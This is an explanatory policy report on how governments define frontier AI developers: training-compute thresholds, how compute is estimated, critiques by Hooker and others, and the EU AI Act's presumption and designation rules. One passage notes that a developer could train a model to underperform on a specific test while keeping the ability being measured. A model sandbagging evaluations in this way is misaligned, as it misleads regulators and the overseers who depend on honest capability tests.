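# How Governments Decide Which Companies Count as Frontier AI Developers

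## Why some AI laws cover only a few developers

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models and exempts most other AI companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The European Union has comparable rules inside its much wider AI Act, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal version. A covered company typically has to publish how it assesses and limits severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human control. It also has to report serious incidents to a public authority. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that current US state bills count a harm as catastrophic if it causes at least 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or about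 $1 billion in damage.

A law that covers only a few developers needs a definition that picks out the right ones, and the word "frontier" is too vague to do that alone. Toner and Fist, who reported in 2023 on a series of expert workshops about this problem, distinguished two meanings. A frontier model can be one at or near the current cutting edge, so that older models drop out of the category as the field advances. Or it can be any model above a certain level of risk, so that the category keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first definition was more feasible for regulation.

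### How developers build a foundation model

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. EU law uses the similar term "general-purpose AI model". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer usually starts by training the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text and computer code, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, then changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this across the whole collection. The resulting model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write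 programs, although the developer never set it those tasks one by one.

After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but rather poor at following instructions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying examples. A person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score can be as simple as whether code passes its tests.

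Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip.) Frontier AI laws set thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the second being ten times the first. Reaching them takes huge numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so training compute also roughly indicates how much money was spent. The computation a finished model performs when it answers users is called inference and is separate from training compute.

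### The case for a narrow law

Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so new abilities will probably appear first in the models that cost the most to train. Toner and Fist put that cost at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, which few companies can afford. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The top group included no models from Anthropic or Google, so the real number was probably higher, but only a handful of firms were involved.

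Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulating frontier models because dangerous abilities can arise in them unexpectedly, sometimes undetected until after release. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and the model or its abilities can spread quickly to people who ignore the original safeguards. A lawmaker who accepts this argument will want the law to apply to developers before release, and preferably before training ends. At that stage the developer knows how much compute it plans to use, even though nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

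The same companies also have the means to comply. Testing a model for weapons knowledge, guarding its weights against theft and answering to auditors all take specialised staff, whom a company that has just paid for one of the largest training runs can hire but a six-person start-up mostly cannot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats fitting rules to a company's resources as ordinary proportionate regulation and gives precedents from other fields. US labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

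Politicians and advocates make much the same argument. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman and co-sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants much stricter rules, with binding federal safety standards and government examiners, but its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also limits them to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers".

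One objection to these narrow laws is that larger models are not necessarily more dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

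There is some evidence that AI systems other than frontier models can be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A list of molecules is a long way from a weapon, but the system that produced it was nothing like a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude such systems from their definition. They argue that someone who builds a tool to maximise toxicity intends or at least foresees the harm, so more targeted laws can deal with that person.

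That answers the point about specialised models fairly well, but it is a weaker answer for general-purpose models that catch up using less compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, and a developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). An ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP may later appear in one trained with a fraction of that compute. A law that covers only the cutting edge will miss the later model. A law based on risk would cover it, but would also cover more and more of the small developers the narrow law was supposed to spare. The narrow law is therefore easiest to defend as a source of early warning, because what the largest developers find in their own models gives governments some notice of what others will be able to build later. Newsom was right that it is weak as a complete defence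 against dangerous AI.

### Three questions inside one definition

Lawmakers writing a frontier AI law have to answer three separate questions: which models it covers, which companies it covers, and which of those companies have the heaviest duties.

Suppose one company trains an enormous model and several small ones, and a second company fine-tunes the enormous model for use in hospitals. Legislators must decide which models the law covers, including whether the small ones count and whether the hospital version is a new model or a copy of the old one. They must also decide whether the second company is a developer under the law or merely a customer, and whether a parent company or other affiliate counts together with the company that did the training. After that, they can decide which developers should have the heaviest duties. If two companies have each trained an enormous model, but one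 has billions in revenue and the other has almost none, the legislature may want to require less of the second.

California's SB 53, passed after an earlier bill was vetoed, covers any company that trains a large enough model but reserves its heaviest duties for those that also pass a revenue test. A company with little revenue can still be a frontier developer under the law, but it has fewer obligations. CSIS misses this distinction when it describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developer passes the revenue test. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, reserves its heaviest duties for certain models, and even a small company bears them if it provides one.

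Keeping the questions apart also makes compromise easier. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, made this point in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, sent to a working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. They wrote that arguments over scope too often get stuck on whether a threshold is too burdensome for some class of company. Moving the threshold is often a poor remedy. A legislature can instead keep it and give that class lighter duties or exempt it outright.

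### Four standards for judging a definition

The working group had already named three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Weil and colleagues proposed four more, which work well as standards for comparing whole definitions. A definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear, and be flexible.

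A measure tracks risk if it rises and falls with the danger the law addresses. Training compute does this reasonably well but indirectly, because it correlates with a model's abilities, which correlate with risk. Direct tests of dangerous abilities track risk more closely, but they are harder to define and their results arrive late. Bommasani and colleagues explain that this delay matters because a government can hardly expect a company to have handled its training data in a prescribed way if the company learns only after releasing the model that the law applies.

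US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people and businesses respond by splitting large payments into smaller ones. They expect AI developers to become similarly creative about how they count compute if strict duties depend on it. Weil and colleagues are less worried because training compute contributes so much to a model's abilities that a developer cannot easily do without it, though they concede that distillation is a real difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, citing an earlier AI policy in New York.

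A clear definition lets a company predict whether the law will apply to it. Weil and colleagues admit that every exact line is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. But the compute that companies use in training runs often differs by a factor of ten or more, so most developers will know which side of a compute threshold they are on. Many of them would be unsure whether a law covered them if it instead used a phrase like "poses a severe risk to public safety".

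An adaptable definition stays accurate as the technology changes, either because the measure adjusts automatically or because someone has the power to update it. Fixed numbers adapt poorly, and Weil and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to go out of date unless someone updates it. They note that the final draft of SB 1047 provided no way to update its thresholds except to adjust them for inflation.

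No single measure does well on all four criteria. A compute threshold is clear and fairly hard to evade, but it goes out of date quickly. Tests of a model's abilities track risk more closely, but they give companies less certainty in advance about whether a law will cover them. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues and Weil and colleagues both recommend using compute as a first filter, followed by another test.

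A legal definition can be over-inclusive, covering developers that do not pose the risk the law is aimed at, or under-inclusive, missing developers that do. If a law covered every company with large revenues that trains any AI model, a supermarket chain with a small model for predicting milk sales would count as a frontier developer. A law that covered only companies with many thousands of employees could miss DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that Bommasani and colleagues cite as proof that a small organisation can build a very influential model. They add that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount, and they advise against general tests of company size. California and New York nevertheless adopted such a test, but they apply it only to companies that have already trained a very large model, so the supermarket chain would not be covered.

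### The main laws and proposals

The instruments below differ considerably in legal force. The dates for the EU and the states come from CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026 and describes the Illinois bill as recently approved. In August ARI counted three states with frontier safety laws, which fits California, New York and Illinois. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The British entry is the government's promise to legislate, made in the King's Speech, its yearly programme of bills.

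| Instrument | Date | Status at that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Enacted |
| UK bill on the most powerful AI models | July 2024 | Promised |
| SB 1047 (California) | September 2024 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Signed into law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Signed into law |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | By June 2026 | Approved |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | June 2026 | Issued; voluntary for companies |
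| FRONTIER Act (US House, H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Introduced; before two committees |

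## Thresholds on training compute

Most frontier AI laws start with a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which the law covers a model and therefore its developer. The usual thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. Developers estimate the total from either the model's design or the hardware they train it on.

### How to estimate training compute

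The estimate of compute from the design is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) times the number of training tokens times 6. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

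Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what leading models used at the start of 2025 according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is above 10^25 operations and a little over a third of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

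Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the lower threshold.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the training time, and by utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training on Nvidia's H800 chip. The H800 has the same peak speed as the better-known H100,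 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If a company runs 50,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilisation, the estimate is:

50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This run is above both thresholds. At 20% utilisation, however, the same chips would perform about 8.5 × 10^25 operations in the same 100 days, which is below 10^26. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how long it trained may therefore be unable to tell whether the model exceeded 10^26. The company can measure its utilisation and check the result against the model's design.

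### Why regulators like the measure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of compute as a legal test. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) falls fairly regularly as developers add compute. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them.

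Meta's Llama 3 models are a reasonable test of whether more training compute makes models perform better. Meta released eight text models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so its methods had little time to improve between them. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would be than GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or slightly better. This is one blogger's extrapolation from one company's models, but it fits the general pattern.

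A company can also calculate how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins, because it has to settle the number of parameters and tokens before it commits tens of thousands of chips for months. A law can therefore require the company to protect the model's weights from theft during training.

Training compute is a single number that outsiders can partly check. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the training data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler also consider compute harder to game than a benchmark. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect, whereas cutting compute makes the model worse.

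Finally, the cost of compute keeps small developers below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per chip per hour, which they called rather optimistic. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00, the 50,000-chip run described above would cost $180 million to $360 million.

These prices cover only the final training run. Companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A company that learns from others which methods work might skip many of those experiments, so the price of its final run may be closer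 to its true cost than it would be for a pioneer.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, lower loss generally makes the model more capable, and greater capability generally makes it riskier, but each of these links is imperfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

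Heim and Koessler propose matching the duty to the quality of the measure. A crude measure should trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They accept a few precautions from the start, such as strong security for the weights, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

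Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and investigates thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user base that large is a good reason to check a platform for harm, though it doesn't show that the platform is harmful.

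I think this argument deals much better with over-inclusion than with under-inclusion.

Models above the compute threshold go through some tests, and if a model is harmless, its developer can then be released from further duties. A dangerous model below the threshold is not tested unless the law covers it in some other way.

### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour.

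The order left it to the Secretary to define which models were covered and to update that definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integers were included because a developer could in principle train with whole-number arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations would miss. A separate provision covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, whether or not anyone had trained a large model on them.

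The threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological models generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose ones, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) noted that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about six without presenting a clearly different risk from earlier models. Galactica, a general science model with some ability to work with biological sequences, would probably have been subject to the higher threshold because most of its training data was not biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology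 at all, because there is much less evidence of scaling laws in that field, data quality matters more, and a low threshold covers many laboratories.

At first, the 10^26 threshold had the opposite problem. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above it, and they read the order as aimed at models beyond the frontier of the time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), before any publicly known model had crossed its main threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 in its data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

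The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was a stopgap that the Commerce Department was supposed to replace, but it remained in use after the order ended and became part of state law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule, also used 10^26. California's legislature put the figure into SB 1047 and then into SB 53, which repeats the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and New York adopted it in the RAISE Act.

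### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI at the AI company Cohere, objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. If a threshold is meant to mark where new dangers appear, someone should be able to name those dangers and show that they appear there. The harms that researchers had linked to model size, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occurred in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

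Hooker doubts that anyone could supply the missing evidence. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but regulators need to know when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability. Specific abilities often improve erratically with compute, although coding has improved quite predictably. Researchers also fit many scaling laws to fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires training a model.

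Smaller models were also catching up. Over about two years, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Better data, fine-tuning and distillation improve a model while adding little to its training compute. Hooker argues that a fixed threshold suits a stable quantity like birth weight or blood alcohol, but that the relationship between compute and performance changes far too quickly for one.

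Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents a shorter version of this case to policymakers. Cohere has a commercial interest in the argument because it develops models, including some of the small ones that do well in Hooker's comparisons. That is a reason to check the examples, though it does not make them wrong.

Some of Hooker's comparisons show less than they seem to. Hooker often compares parameter counts, which are only one factor in training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 120 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Many of the comparisons also set a newer model against an older one. They show that methods improved, but they are weak evidence of whether a developer with today's methods gets a better model by using ten times the compute. The Llama 3 results suggest that more compute does produce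 a better model when the methods are the same.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. If compute only selects models for closer examination, it does not have to predict which ones are dangerous. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though small models sometimes beat larger ones.

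Both sides rely on an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker takes this as evidence that training compute misses much of what makes a model powerful, while Heim and Koessler take it as a reason to set the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, as a safety margin.

Hooker's complaint that the 10^26 threshold lacks a justification still stands. The best defence of choosing it in 2023 is that it was just above the compute used to train the largest existing models, and nobody yet knew what to expect from larger ones. That made it a sensible place to start looking, but it doesn't justify keeping the same number in 2026.

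### What has weakened the link since 2024

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It also describes these estimates as extremely uncertain, and says better training data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but bases this on the prices of running models rather than training them.

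At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 60 each year. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, with the levels weighted by judgement.

The spread greatly affects how long a fixed threshold stays useful. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could reproduce the ability with 10^25 FLOP after about two years. At a factor of 10 it would take one year, and at a factor of 60 about seven months. A legislature could easily take longer than seven months to amend the threshold.

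Reinforcement learning has also changed the relationship. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the training that followed pre-training usually took about 1% as much compute, and they recommended leaving it out of the count. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, made it worthwhile from around September 2024 to use far more compute on this later stage. The methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

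In an example from Epoch AI, a developer without the new methods might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With them, the developer could get similar overall performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. This tenfold reduction in pre-training spending is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark, but if it is right, it uses up the whole safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested.

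OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. A threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. OpenAI would still have counted as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but any duties that attach to individual models might not have applied to GPT-5.

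The models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the training compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year, which would compound to more than fifty times. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to that date, yet assessments did not show it to be markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

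Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after it is trained. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a threshold might match models above it if its user lets it work on each problem for long enough. But someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute per answer would probably waste most of it, because using that much effectively takes substantial further research.

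If lawmakers counted the compute used to generate answers toward the threshold, coverage would depend on how each customer runs the model. A developer could be below the threshold on the day of release and above it a month later because of how a customer used the model.

Caputo feared in January 2025 that laws built around pre-training would lose their effect as companies turned to reasoning and inference and many more firms became able to build frontier models. The argument rested partly on reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing returns. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute with GPT-5 to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year.

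Training compute is a good way to separate the few companies that can afford enormous training runs from everyone else, but a poor way to rank those companies' models or to compare a new model with one trained two years earlier. A hundredfold difference in compute between two models from the same year almost certainly indicates a difference in capability, though a threefold difference may well not.

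One possible fix is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods. If a new technique lets a developer match an older model with a quarter of the operations, each operation counts as four. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against this for now. Effective compute would lose much of raw compute's appeal because researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use for the adjustment, the developer would not know the result until after training, and checking it could expose trade secrets.

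### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A law could set the threshold relative to other models rather than at a fixed number. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the training compute of whichever model currently has the most, or to a tenth of that amount. The threshold would then rise as the largest training runs grew, and the law would keep covering only developers near the frontier.

Hooker proposes a percentile threshold that would give extra scrutiny each year to the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. Governments already use relative thresholds. The EU, for instance, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so the threshold moves as incomes rise. A percentile would also give regulators a steady supply of models to examine, which Hooker thinks would help new AI safety institutes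 build expertise.

The number of models this covers depends on which models are ranked. Epoch AI counted about 70 notable base models in 2023, and 5% to 10% of those is four to seven. If the ranking included every published model, however small, the same percentage would cover far more.

The main drawback of a relative threshold is that developers cannot know in advance what it will be. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will rise to about 1.1 × 10^26 after six months and 2.5 × 10^26 after a year. A company that starts a 10^26 FLOP run today would be above the threshold at the start but could be just below it when the run finishes six months later.

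Whether that happens depends on what a developer's competitors do, and they may keep their training runs secret. Even the starting figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI can only list the runs it knows about. A developer deciding whether to hire a safety team or pay for stronger security would have to guess the size of a competitor's unreleased model.

A relative threshold can also stop covering a model whose risks have not changed. If one company trains a much larger model, the threshold rises, and a competitor's older model can fall below it. This is acceptable only if the law is meant to give early warning about frontier models.

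A regulator could remove most of the uncertainty by collecting compute figures confidentially and publishing a fixed threshold once a year. The US government does something similar with the dollar threshold for exempt consumer credit transactions, which it adjusts annually for inflation. Developers would know the threshold for the coming year, but it would lag behind the frontier. With fivefold annual growth, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would equal one fiftieth of the new largest run a year later.

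## The EU test: a compute presumption and designation of models

The EU's AI Act combines a relative definition with a fixed compute threshold. It reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the field advances. Nobody can test an unfinished model against that standard, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. The company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold that meet the standard.

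The Act calls the company a "provider", which usually means whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

### Which models are general-purpose

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from most of the documentation. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

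Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition has no numerical threshold, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, supply an indicative test. A model is probably general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

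The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind that figure came from universities and research non-profits and were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

The test gives only a first guess, whether a model falls above or below 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech passes the test but is not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. A model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do many things well. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

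### From "high-impact capabilities" to 10^25 FLOP

Article 3 defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

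Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP presumption applies to the first condition. The Commission can add other benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Unless it does, a provider has to notify the Commission only if the model passes 10^25 FLOP or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the category.

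The Commission accepts that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of ability, but the compute threshold is fixed and covers more models as training runs grow. The threshold can therefore come to include models that do not meet the definition. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP used only one twenty-fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, yet the Act presumes that it is among the most advanced unless the provider shows otherwise.

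### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. A provider that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. It must report its estimate to two significant digits and explain how it arrived at the figure. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use during training and after release.

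With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model will be far less capable than the best ones. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25, so the case should be easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

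A provider cannot keep a model out of the category by promising safeguards, such as filtering dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk and the filter is one way of managing it. This seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid supervision of its safeguards by pointing to them.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify again if the facts change substantially.

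Article 52 lets a provider argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, but it offers later review only for models the Commission has designated. A model that was among the best when it was trained could therefore keep its extra duties long after better models have overtaken it. That makes sense if an old model is still dangerous, but it fits poorly with a definition based on the most advanced models.

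### Designation below the threshold

A compute threshold misses models that reach high capability with little compute, and it can also miss models that matter for other reasons. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives reach, scalability and scaffolding as examples of how a model behind the state of the art might still pose systemic risks. Scaffolding is software around a model that, for example, gives it tools or lets it work through a task in many steps.

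The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must explain its reasons.

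Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
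- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

On the sixth criterion, the annex presumes high reach once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Passing that number settles this criterion but does not classify the model. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. A cheap model that drafts customer-service emails could well have 10,000 business users without being dangerous.

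It is unclear whether reach could ever be enough without advanced capabilities. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, so a very widely used but ordinary model might qualify. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that it would not. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which does not represent the Commission's position. The centre also set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on categorising models, and the Commission drew on their advice for the guidelines.

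The provider of a designated model takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

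### What counts towards 10^25

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which includes more than the final pre-training run. Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
| --- | --- |
| All training that changes the model's weights, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
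| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training a "parent" model that the developer distils |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
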